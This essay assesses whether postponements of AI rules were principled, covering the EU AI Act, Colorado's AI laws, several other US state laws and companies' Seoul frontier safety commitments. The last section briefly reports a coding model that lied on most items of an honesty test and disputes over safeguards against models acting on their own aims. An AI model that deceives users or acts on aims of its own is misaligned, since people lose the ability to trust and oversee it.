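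The same is true of guidance. In its proposal, the European Commission listed the guidelines it was still preparing, including those on which systems count as high-risk, how to meet the requirements and how to report serious incidents. The Act required it to publish the guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, and it missed that deadline. The legislators did not include this duty in the postponement.

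### The missing authorities

Member states had agreed to name their national authorities by 2 August 2025. In Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents companies that test and certify products, says many missed that deadline. Taidi points out that until a state has its authorities in place, it cannot approve the independent bodies that check AI systems before sale.

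The shortage of independent checkers is a serious obstacle for medical devices and other products that need an independent check. It matters much less for the listed areas. There, as the European Union noted in the amending law, only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may currently need such a check. Companies that sell hiring software assess their own products, so the shortage is no reason to delay the rules on hiring.

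A missing authority is still a problem for those rules, because nobody can answer companies' questions or investigate complaints. But the governments caused this problem, and in the same law they gave themselves another year to open their regulatory sandboxes.

### Who writes the standards and who wanted more time

CEN and CENELEC write the AI standards in a joint committee whose experts come from national standards bodies. Many of these experts work for companies, partly because companies have the technical knowledge and can pay staff to attend. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies, and far fewer from civil society groups.

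Companies that would gain from a delay thus helped write the documents whose lateness justified it. That is a conflict of interest, but it does not show that anyone worked slowly on purpose. Committees that need broad agreement are often slow, and a company that wants legal certainty has a reason to finish. Records of who proposed and who blocked each draft would help settle whether anyone stalled, but outsiders can see little of the committee's work. The European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, asked the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 27 November 2026).

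In July 2025, more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, publicly called for a two-year "clock-stop". A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one. In between, the standards bodies had missed their second deadline and many governments had failed to name their authorities, so the Commission had new facts to cite. It had also faced months of pressure, and nothing on the public record shows whether the new facts or the pressure mattered more.

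Businesses did not all want the same thing. Parliament's research service, in a briefing on the European Commission's proposal, reports these positions:

- Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecommunications companies, wanted the high-risk rules to start a full year after the standards were in place.
- CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for fixed dates, and legislators adopted the very dates it named. They were also the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, so the match is weak evidence of influence.
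- SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted the start tied to standards and official guidance.
- In the Commission's own consultation, small businesses asked for support tools and guidance more than for changes to the law.

The small businesses had a good point. Guidance would have removed the obstacle, whereas postponing the rules only gave everyone more time without removing it.

### The case that the delay went too far

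In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities accepted that some of the reasons for the delay were "at least partially objective" and not fully under the Commission's control. But they worried about how a delay would affect people's rights while AI was changing so quickly.

Their phrase about control is fair when applied to the standards and the national authorities, but the Commission was also late with its own guidance.

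The two authorities also examined a proposed simplification that had nothing to do with missing standards. Under the Act, a company whose system is used in a listed area can decide that the system is not high-risk because it performs only a minor task, but the company must register that decision publicly. The Commission wanted to abolish this duty. The EDPB and EDPS pointed out that, on the Commission's own figures, abolishing it would save at most 1,485 companies about €100 each, or €148,500 a year in total. They thought it would also encourage companies to claim the exemption carelessly. Legislators kept the duty in a shorter form.

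Civil society groups objected to reopening the law at all. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, several European organisations argue that the Commission should have worked on guidance, enforcement and timely standards instead. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told Euronews that the proposal amounted to deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". That seems exaggerated, since hospitals, banks and small software firms also have to comply with the high-risk rules. But the groups were right that the Commission had an alternative, at least for the guidance.

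DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology trade association, also objected to how the Commission packaged the changes. It wanted a separate law to postpone the high-risk rules quickly, followed by a slower debate on their content. It warned that legislators would rush the other amendments because the delay had to take effect in time. Belgium's comments on the draft, published by the Council of the European Union, show this pressure. Belgium supported the aim of a Spanish proposal for a new ban but did not want it to delay the package.

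A law that changed only the dates would also have answered part of the civil society objection. Opponents of deregulation could then have voted against weakening the Act without voting to keep a deadline that many companies could not sensibly meet. Instead, Parliament voted on the delay and the other changes together, and support fell from 569 votes in March to 423 in June, while abstentions rose from 23 to 174.

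Raposo criticizes the delay from the opposite side, arguing that the problem is the Act's design. The standards are meant to cover fields as different as health care and policing, but a standard that works in health care may mean little in policing. Few independent bodies are competent to check a product under several EU laws at once. A company waiting for a standard may therefore still not have one when the new date arrives.

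This is a good argument that delay alone is not enough. It is less convincing about what time can achieve, because the first standard did appear, three years after the Commission requested it. But if Raposo is right about the design, the remaining standards may be published on time and still be of little use to a hospital or a school. Legislators would then have to amend the requirements themselves rather than postpone them again.

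### A start date tied to the standards

Under the European Commission's proposal, the rules would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that companies had adequate support, or on fixed deadlines if it never did. This support "may include" standards, common specifications and guidelines, so the Commission would have had much freedom to decide when it was adequate.

PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* (2026) reports that Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara, who steered the law through Parliament, agreed that a postponement was necessary but wanted the dates written into the law. The Council was also worried about uncertainty, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the data protection authorities had asked whether a movable deadline would undermine certainty.

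Legislators chose the latest start dates that the Commission's proposal allowed, so the rules will start either on the same day as they would have under the proposal or later. For example, if the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that enough support was available, the rules on hiring software would have started on 1 September. Under the final law they start three months later, however early the standards are ready. The fixed date helps companies plan, but it rules out earlier protection for job applicants.

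That chance was probably small, given the pace of the standards work. Making the rules wait for the standards would also have let companies on the standards committee delay the rules for everyone by taking longer over a draft. A fixed date gives those companies a reason to finish, because the rules will apply to them whether or not the standards exist. On balance, the fixed dates seem the better choice, though legislators could have improved them by requiring the Commission to adopt common specifications if the standards were not ready by, say, the spring of 2027.

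### One copy is enough

The later start date also widens the exemption for systems already on the market. According to recital 39 of the amending law, the exemption covers a type and model of system, so one unit sold before the start date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model.

If a company sells one copy of a new hiring program to an employer on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling identical copies to other employers for years without meeting any of the high-risk requirements. A rival that first sells a similar program two days later has to meet all of them.

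Companies update software often, and many programs will lose the exemption when they change significantly. But a company could hold back an improvement, including one that would make its program fairer, to keep the exemption. The EDPB and EDPS noted that they had objected as early as 2021 to exempting existing systems.

None of the reasons in recital 40 required a later cut-off date for the exemption. Legislators could have delayed the duties until December 2027 and left the cut-off at August 2026. Systems that came to market between those dates would then have had to comply from December 2027. Their developers would have had to pay to adapt products designed before the standards existed, but they would have known from the start that the rules were coming.

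### The eight questions applied

1. *Is the obligation intact?* Mostly, for the listed areas. For products it is narrower. Legislators moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. They also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that software which only improves convenience or performance does not count unless its failure would endanger people. These may be sensible changes, but they are changes to the rules and have nothing to do with needing more time.

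2. *Is the constraint specific, and can outsiders check it?* Yes. Anyone can see whether a standard has appeared in the Official Journal or whether a government has named its authority. The European Commission relied mainly on its own analysis and on consultations, but the basic facts do not depend on its word.

3. *Did the EU create the constraint?* To a large extent. Governments controlled the appointment of authorities and the Commission controlled the guidance. Only the standards were mainly in other hands, and even there the Commission set an unrealistic timetable and had a substitute available. The companies that must comply did not cause the missing guidance or authorities, so they have a better claim to more time than the institutions that granted it.

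4. *Is there funded work to remove it?* Some. The standards bodies have sped up their procedures, and legislators set dates for parts of the Commission's work, such as guidelines by 1 August 2027 on applying the Act alongside product safety laws. But they set no dates for the standards. They wrote only that the Commission "should ensure" that support is ready in due time, in a recital, which does not bind anyone by itself. The Commission estimated that its new supervisory tasks would need 53 full-time staff, but that is a separate job from getting standards written.

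5. *Do the feasible parts apply now?* Only some of them. The general-purpose model duties and most transparency rules went ahead, and this was a real achievement given that some companies wanted a broader pause. Within the high-risk rules, however, legislators postponed everything that companies and users must do. The data protection authorities had suggested keeping the date for some of these duties, and legislators did not follow the suggestion.

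6. *Does the delay end by itself?* Yes, on fixed dates and without another vote. There is no automatic fallback if the standards are late, so companies may again face rules without the tools to follow them, and they will again have a reason to ask for more time.

7. *Who bears the risk?* People whom the systems assess, such as job applicants, pupils and asylum seekers. Data protection and discrimination law still protect them, but they may never learn that a program treated them unfairly, and money cannot easily make up for a lost career or a wrongful deportation. On the other side, the European Commission estimated that the change of dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Without an impact assessment, nobody set that sum against the harm.

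8. *Has the date moved before?* The legal date had not. The target for the standards had already moved from April to August 2025 and then to the end of 2026.

### A justified delay with an unjustified part

The postponement was principled for the technical requirements. Companies had good reason to want agreed standards for measuring accuracy, robustness and data quality, and people were still developing them. This holds even though the EU was partly to blame for the delay, because holding companies to the old date would not have produced the standards any sooner.

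The length of the postponement is also defensible. If the remaining standards are finished by the end of 2026 and the Commission takes three months to publish their references, as it did for the first standard, companies can rely on them from about the end of March 2027. The six months the Commission originally allowed for adapting would then end in late September. The rules start two months later, which is a modest margin. The margin for products is also modest, since twelve months would end in March 2028, about four months before the rules start.

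Postponing the duties that need no standard was stalling, whatever anyone intended. Nothing in recital 40 explains why employers needed until December 2027 to tell workers about a system or put a competent person in charge of it. Uncertainty about which systems were high-risk before the Commission published its guidelines may excuse the delay in doubtful cases, but the Act expressly lists software that filters job applications and evaluates candidates, so many employers already knew that the duties would apply to them. The lack of an authority to enforce these duties in some countries is also a weak defence, because many employers obey the law without waiting for an inspector, and workers in countries that had named an authority on time lost the protection as well.

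The wider exemption also went further than the missing standards required. Its effects will last longest, because an unchanged system can stay exempt even after every standard has been published.

### What the standards work could change in 2027

The standards bodies' target of late 2026 looked optimistic in October, when they had finished only one standard. If the others are ready by the spring of 2027, the case for the delay will be strong and companies will have little excuse for being unprepared. If they are not ready until the summer, companies may have only two or three months to use them before the rules for listed areas begin, and some will ask for another postponement.

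The Commission could prevent this by drafting common specifications now and adopting them if the standards do not arrive. This would duplicate some work, and the standards bodies might resent it. But if the Commission asked for a second postponement without having tried, it would be relying on a gap it had been able to fill since the summer of 2025, and that would be stalling even for the technical requirements.

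## Were the delays to AI laws in the United States principled?

Colorado enacted the first broad American law on AI in May 2024 and has never applied it. Legislators postponed it once, mainly to gain time to change it, then replaced it with a narrower law due to start on 1 January 2027. The European Union had a stronger justification for its own delay because it could cite missing technical standards.

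### A law signed with reservations

SB 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act, was meant to stop AI from discriminating when companies use it to make important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. The law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess their systems' effects and tell people when AI was involved. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

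Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI bill on 17 May 2024 and wrote to legislators the same day about his "reservations". Mayer Brown's *Colorado Governor Signs Comprehensive AI Bill* (2024) quotes him urging them to "fine tune the provisions". He feared that a patchwork of state rules would hold back innovation, but The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that he was comfortable with the bill because its late start left "ample time for any improvements". Four weeks later Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's main sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, publicly promised to narrow the law and said they were open to delaying it.

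A phase-in normally gives companies time to prepare. This one also gave opponents twenty months to change the law, and companies that expected changes had little reason to start preparing.

The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, complained that the law defined AI so broadly that it could cover all software. The association also expected people to appeal any decision they disliked, since they could not tell whether an algorithm had discriminated against them. Several trade groups wrote to Polis that legislators had ignored most of their concerns (AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024)).

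Consumer advocates wanted a stronger law, because AI was already discriminating in background checks and job application screening. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights group, thought the enforcement was weak and the exemption for small businesses too wide, but said the bill was as good as he could hope for.

### The postponement of 2025

In spring 2025 Rodriguez introduced SB 25-318, which would have narrowed the law and delayed it until 2027. Some small businesses would have had until 2029, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *What’s Next After Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law*. The technology association still opposed the bill. On 5 May Rodriguez asked a Senate committee to shelve it, and the committee agreed by five votes to two.

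The Colorado Sun (2025) reported the arguments at that hearing. Jenifer Waller of the Colorado Bankers Association said that banks would have to notify customers every time they blocked a card payment as possible fraud. This was a specific defect that legislators could fix. Kjersten Forseth, a union lobbyist, said that the sponsors had given industry "90% of what they wanted" and that companies were already using AI on workers without telling them.

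Later that day Polis, Weiser, Denver's mayor and three members of Congress asked legislators to delay the law until January 2027. One legislator tried to add that date to another bill, but Government Technology reports that Representative Brianna Titone blocked the attempt with a filibuster.

Polis put the AI law on the agenda of a special session in August, called mainly to address a $750 million state budget shortfall. Consumer groups, unions and some businesses reached a tentative deal on a Sunday, but it collapsed on Monday over how far AI companies should be liable for discrimination. Rodriguez blamed the large technology companies. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said the deal "fell short" and that Colorado could now write clearer rules, according to the Kiowa County Press.

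Rodriguez then replaced his thirteen-page rewrite with an instruction to change every "February 1, 2026" in the law to "June 30, 2026" (Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*). The House first voted to delay the law until October, then passed the June delay by 48 votes to 14 (National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado’s AI Act* (2025)).

Polis argued that the law as written would impose high costs on businesses and state and local government (Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025)). Representative Michael Carter, who had sponsored an industry-backed rival bill, asked for "breathing room" to get the law right. Titone took her name off the bill and told The Colorado Sun that she would not support "kicking the can down the road".

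### The lawsuit and the replacement law

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block the law. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), xAI argued that the rules on discrimination would force developers to change their models' output to fit the state's views, violating the First Amendment. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. It objected that the law required companies to prevent unintended differences between groups, such as races or sexes, while allowing some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

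Weiser agreed with xAI and the Justice Department to suspend enforcement, and the court approved this on 27 April. Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. They passed it by 9 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). A task force convened by the governor had spent six months developing the policy behind the bill.

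| Duty | Under SB 26-189 |
|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI | Gone |
| Run a risk management programme | Gone |
| Carry out impact assessments | Gone |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Gone |
| Tell people that a system will influence an important decision about them | Kept; a prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Explain an unfavourable decision | Kept, within 30 days |
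| Let people correct wrong data | Kept |
| Offer review by a person | Kept, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Give companies that use a system information about its uses and limits | Kept |

The new law exempts fraud prevention, which deals with the bankers' complaint. It also exempts most health care and most decisions by insurers that already comply with a separate state law on algorithms. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue. The new law is stricter in a few respects. It drops the old law's partial exemption for businesses with fewer than 50 workers, and it voids contracts that make one company pay for another's unlawful discrimination.

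The sponsors of Colorado's revised AI law said it would let people find out why a system had refused them a job or a home, without overburdening businesses (Colorado Senate Democrats, *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*). EPIC, a privacy group, regretted the loss of "important safety and testing requirements" (*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). Both descriptions are accurate. People will be able to ask about a decision after it has gone against them, but companies, though still subject to ordinary discrimination law, no longer have a specific duty to look for bias beforehand.

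### A start date without enforcement

The law requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027, the day it starts. Weiser's department published a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date in a 20 November column, *A view from DC*.

Business groups want more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months after the final rules appear. Failing that, the Chamber would accept a grace period or staggered dates that start with the most important duties. Weiser's department has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw replies that this does not bind future decisions. That is a fair point, particularly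 because Weiser's final term ends in January. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules at the hearing.

The court order may matter more than any of these requests. It also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) gives xAI 28 days after the final rules to ask for an injunction, an order blocking the law. The attorney general may not investigate or punish any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. If Weiser adopts the rules on 31 December, xAI can wait until 28 January to file, and the judge will then need time to decide. A company that tells nobody about its hiring software in January 2027 will therefore probably never be penalized for it under this law. The suspension was still in place in early October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

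It made sense in April to stop litigating a law that legislators were about to replace. It is harder to see why the attorney general should have agreed in advance not to enforce a replacement that nobody had introduced. Magistrate Judge Chung found that the stay "does not negatively impact nonparties", but job applicants are not parties to the case, and they lose whatever protection enforcement would have given them.

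### Colorado's two delays compared

The answers to the eight questions differ for the postponement of August 2025 and the replacement law of May 2026.

| | Delay to June 2026 | Delay to January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation intact? | Yes, only the date changed | No, four main duties went |
| Specific constraint that outsiders can check? | No, mainly a disagreement about what the law should say | Partly, the attorney general had to write rules |
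| Self-made? | Largely, by the legislature and governor | Largely, because a new law needed new rules |
| Funded work? | A task force, but on rewriting the law | Yes, though the law provides only $46,190 and two-fifths of a post |
| Feasible parts in force? | No | No |
| Ends by itself? | On paper, though legislators planned to reopen the law first | The law has a fixed date, but the stay on enforcement does not |
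| Who bears the risk? | People whom AI wrongly refuses jobs, loans or homes | The same people |
| Date moved before? | No, but two attempts in May 2025 had failed | Yes, once |

The 2025 postponement was stalling. Its best defence is that companies should not have to comply with one version of a law and then, a few months later, with another. That is a real burden, but the legislature had caused it by failing to agree in the fifteen months since the law was signed. The same argument would justify delaying any law that somebody hopes to amend. It also does not apply to the duty to tell people about AI, which is in both the 2024 law and its replacement. Companies could have started complying with that duty in February 2026 without wasting the work.

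The legislature openly voted to drop the duty of care and the impact assessments, which was a partial repeal. The earlier delay made that repeal easier. If the law had taken effect in February 2026, legislators would have had at least some evidence of what assessments cost and what they found. Instead, they had to rely on predictions that the same people had been making since 2024.

The delay from May 2026 to January 2027 is partly justified for the duties that survived. SB 26-189 requires the attorney general to write rules on how companies explain unfavourable decisions and on correction and human review, and seven and a half months is not long to draft rules and hear objections. But the law does not require rules for the basic notice, which a company can give by posting a link, so delaying that notice until January was stalling too.

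The Chamber's request for another year has some merit where the final rules are complicated and arrive days before they apply. A short grace period for explanations and human review would be reasonable if the rules stated its end date. Delaying every duty by another year would set the third start date after February 2026, and the Chamber's own suggestion of staggered dates shows that companies do not need the extra year for all of them.

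### California's veto and the law that followed

In California, Newsom had more freedom than Polis because he had not signed anything. SB 1047 covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors from 2026, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm.

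Besides asking for empirical evidence, Newsom objected in his veto message of 29 September 2024 that the bill regulated models according to their size. He wrote that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that the bill applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. But he also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and promised to work with legislators and experts on the subject.

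The experts reported in June 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. Since January 2026, the law has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. It protects employees who report dangers. It leaves out the vetoed bill's audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing models that are too risky.

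SB 53 also uses the 10²⁶ threshold, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. By signing it, Newsom accepted a measure of size after all. He could have thought, without contradicting himself, that size was good enough for deciding who must publish documents but not who may release a model. Still, his signing SB 53 suggests that he objected more to how much SB 1047 demanded than to which models it covered.

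Refusing one rule and adopting a narrower one a year later can be gradualism, but on Simmons's test the narrower rule has to be part of a strategy for reaching the full goal. SB 53 doesn't commit the state to stronger duties or set a date for them. It does produce information that could support them, because state officials have to publish yearly summaries of the incidents that companies report and recommend updates to the law's definitions. SB 53 can reasonably be called a first step if legislators use that information to decide whether to require audits. If they never return to the question, it will have been a compromise, though possibly a good one.

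Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was not stalling, and most of the eight questions do not apply to it. He had promised only to work on a replacement, and he kept that promise within a year. The veto still had a downside, because the bill would also have required incident reports and protected whistleblowers. Newsom could not keep those parts, because a governor of California has to sign or veto such a bill as a whole.

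### Schedules set at the start in New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, its law on the largest AI developers, in June 2025. That version would have taken effect 90 days after signing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December, after legislative leaders agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and moved its effective date to 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

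New York's delay is a phase-in, because the later date was part of the bargain under which the bill became law. The state also needed time to set up an office to oversee developers, and by November 2026 that work had advanced far enough for companies to register. This reason is weaker for incident reports, because most of the companies concerned have had to report incidents to California since January 2026 and could have sent New York a copy. The delay is short and ends without another vote, and the obligation and its date are otherwise intact. On the whole the delay was principled, though the reporting duty could have started a few months earlier.

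Illinois has the better-designed schedule. SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 but doesn't require large developers to undergo annual independent audits until 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315 in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require such audits.

An auditor cannot check whether a company follows its safety framework until the company has one and has used it for a while. Auditors need time to prepare too, because few people have audited an advanced AI developer before. Illinois delayed the audits but lets the duties that need no auditor start first. The delay is principled now, but it will remain so only if somebody uses 2027 to train auditors and agree on methods. Otherwise, companies will be able to say in December that no qualified auditor exists.

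### Waiting for a national rule

Polis wrote in 2024 that he hoped Colorado's law would further the discussion of AI "especially at the national level". Many companies go further and argue that states should not regulate AI until Congress does. They have a point that differing state laws raise compliance costs. Zweifel-Keegan notes that California's privacy rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027 and have "vastly different thresholds" from Colorado's. A company that operates in both states has to work out which of its systems each law covers.

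Waiting for a national rule makes sense only if one is coming, so people who recommend waiting should be able to say what the rule would require and when it would take effect.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI, without setting national safety rules to replace them. Polis supported the moratorium, while Weiser was one of 40 attorneys general who opposed it, according to EPIC. Senators tried to save the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money, and then discussed a five-year version. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

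The proposed ten-year block on state laws had a fixed end date, but nothing would have happened during that time to make those laws unnecessary. Polis's position was also awkward, because he cited the lack of a national approach as a reason to worry about state rules, then supported a bill that would have blocked those rules without creating a national approach.

Supporters in Congress tried to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill late in 2025 and failed. President Trump instead signed an executive order in December. In it, he set up a group in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome, and told officials to draft a proposal for Congress. He singled out Colorado's law, and the department made its first attempt under the order to overturn a state AI law by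 intervening in xAI's case.

The White House published its proposal for legislation in March 2026. It asked Congress to override state laws that place an undue burden on AI, and advised against creating a new federal regulator. It recommended some protections, such as those for children, but no national version of Colorado's rules on hiring and lending, and no date for such rules to start. As of the end of April, efforts in Congress to override state AI laws had failed (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). In July the administration made another proposal directed at state AI laws. It named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

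One bill did have content and a timetable. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers of the most advanced AI to take part in a federal testing programme, which the Department of Energy would set up within 90 days of the bill becoming law. A state that postponed its own rules on catastrophic risk while Congress was voting on that bill would have had a reasonable case. Colorado could not have used the bill to justify delaying its rules on biased hiring software, which the bill did not address.

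The federal government has not accepted the obligations in these state laws, so its attempts to block them are opposition, not stalling. But when state officials use the hope of a national rule to postpone a law they have enacted, the delay has no end, because nobody has scheduled a national rule. Postponing Colorado's law for this reason was stalling.

States can also reduce the patchwork themselves. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and a large developer can probably use much the same safety framework in both states. Colorado's legislators could similarly have agreed with other states on a common notice for job applicants, which would have saved companies money without making anyone wait for Congress.

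## What happens to AI safety promises that carry no penalty?

Before California and New York required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, many of those developers promised to do so. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, but no court or regulator could punish a company for breaking them. Whether companies keep such commitments on time depends on their own willingness and on public attention.

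### What the companies promised in Seoul

The frameworks were due to be published by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. The UK government had announced the agreement almost nine months earlier in its press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a public database, lists what each framework had to cover:

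- The level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, with reasons and examples.
- The safeguards that would keep the risk below that level.
- What the company would do if a model reached it. In the extreme, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Signatories also promised to follow their frameworks, give the work enough resources and tell the public how it was going, apart from sensitive details.

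This obligation is firmer than most voluntary promises because it has a date and a product that anyone can look for. But companies can avoid it in two ways. It covers only "frontier" models, meaning those at least as capable as the most advanced ones, and it lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons. Nobody has the job of deciding whether a company has used either one fairly.

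### Who published on time

Four more companies joined after the summit, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR also keeps a list of the frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which by December 2025 included twelve from the twenty signatories.

| Framework published | Companies |
|---|---|
| By the opening of the Paris summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon |
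| Up to three months late | Nvidia |
| Six months late | xAI |
| Related documents only | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Half of the signatories therefore met the deadline, which was easy for some of them. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had published their frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul commitments.

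No real constraint seems to have stopped the others. A framework is a document, and companies could have copied its structure from existing ones. Magic and Cohere, which are far smaller than Google, finished in time. Some of the missing companies could perhaps say they no longer built frontier models. Inflection, for example, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. But a company in that position could have said so in a single page.

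Location does not explain the pattern either. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but five of the eight companies without one were based outside China.

By June 2026, nearly sixteen months after the deadline, neither the French developer Mistral nor Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists both as signatories without one and gives Mistral the lowest grade of the nine companies it covers. Mistral replied, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalises open models, because customers who download them choose their own safety controls. That could be a reason to write a different kind of framework, but it does not explain having none, since Meta was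 also giving its models away when it published one.

xAI missed two dates. Its draft of February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. It then set itself a deadline of 10 May for a final version and missed that too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. In July, with the framework still overdue, it released its Grok 4 model without any safety report (Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, covered the launch). xAI's framework of August 2025 finally replaced the draft.

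The new framework barred xAI from releasing a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. One week later, Gallagher writes, the company released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model meant for coding.

### What the published frameworks are worth

Publishing a framework fulfils only part of the Seoul promise. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) concluded that most of the original sixteen companies had fallen short on at least one part of the promise, including Meta, which had published its framework on time.

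*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria. The median score was about 18%, while a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. The low scores partly reflect demanding criteria. The more serious finding is that many commitments are so vague that outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept them.

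Two disputes from February 2026 show what this vagueness allows. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were meant only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It added that it had no reliable way to measure that ability. Google released a much stronger version of its Deep Think system and at first pointed to safety tests of an earlier model, though it later said it had run additional tests.

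No outside body could settle either dispute before the release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that these frameworks have no standardised external audits and that their effectiveness is uncertain. A few companies have gone further than the Seoul text required. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, promised to commission outside reviews of whether they follow their own rules.

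### The retreat from promises to pause

The strictest Seoul commitment was to hold back any model that a company could not make safe. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their own versions of it, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. Axios points out that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concern. They may therefore have judged the companies too harshly, but Anthropic's change, at least, is easy to confirm.

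In its original policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The reviewers describe what remains as a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do.

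*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, summarises the main reason the company gave publicly as a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what every leading developer does, so a company that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had put enormous pressure on the company to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think the company had given in.

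Karnofsky has a good point, because a rule that punishes honest test results may produce dishonest ones. The argument about competitors is weaker. Anthropic had plenty of rivals when it made the promise in 2023 and again when it signed in Seoul, so it could foresee this obstacle. The four companies are also each other's competitors. If each says it cannot stop because the rest will not, they are citing a situation they create together, much as the late EU governments did when they cited missing authorities.

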